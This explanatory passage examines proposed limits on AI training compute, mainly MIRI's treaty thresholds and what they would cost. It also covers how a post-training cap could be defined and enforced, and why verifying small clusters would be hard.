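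The usual objection to limiting American companies' compute is competition with China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Limits would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. One reason is that each further gain in ability takes several times more compute than the last, so even a large cut in compute would set American companies back less than it seems.

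### MIRI's proposed treaty limits

Dean and Larsen would let research continue with less compute. MIRI's proposed international agreement would halt work on larger models until developers could build superintelligence safely. Ruiloba Portilla describes the agreement's three limits. The table adds the cost of each amount of training at the earlier rental prices, and how long it would take on a cluster at the size limit in the November rule.

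| Limit | What the agreement would do | Approximate cost | Time on about 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Require declaration, approval and oversight above this | $15,000 | 9 hours |
| 10²³ FLOP of post-training | Prohibit anything above this | $150,000 | 4 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibit training runs above this | $1.5 million | 39 days |

The highest limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. The EU and California laws only add duties for models above their thresholds, whereas this limit would make the 100-billion-parameter example model illegal.

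The separate cap of 10²³ FLOP on post-training deals with existing models. Many developers have models trained with far more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which they could otherwise keep improving through RL. The RL behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, took very roughly 6 × 10²³ FLOP, six times the cap. For the example model, 10²³ FLOP would be enough for about 6 million attempts of 20,000 tokens, compared with 105 million in the earlier RL stage. Some useful RL would remain possible, particularly for a narrow skill, but large general improvements would become much harder. Neither the EU nor California has a separate cap like this, since both count post-training towards a single total.

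The agreement has to define what counts as post-training. If it counted only the updates to the weights, a developer could generate any number of attempts, and only the training on the best ones would count toward the cap. Ruiloba Portilla finds that generating attempts is quickly getting cheaper. The cost of running one set of benchmarks at a fixed level of performance has been falling by a factor of about 73 a year, though other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000. The cap would be harder to get around if it counted every attempt, including the discarded ones, as the European Commission does for synthetic data.

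Longer reasoning weakens the limits somewhat, because it can make up for some missing training. Ruiloba Portilla suggests the agreement allow for this when setting its thresholds, but still considers the limits workable.

Verification is the greater problem. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes a large cluster or a very long time, but about 100 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in three days. That many chips fit in an ordinary server room and draw roughly as much power as BLOOM's training did. To monitor runs of that size, inspectors would have to track small clusters all over the world, most of which do other work, and a chip registry would have to include sales that export officials now ignore.
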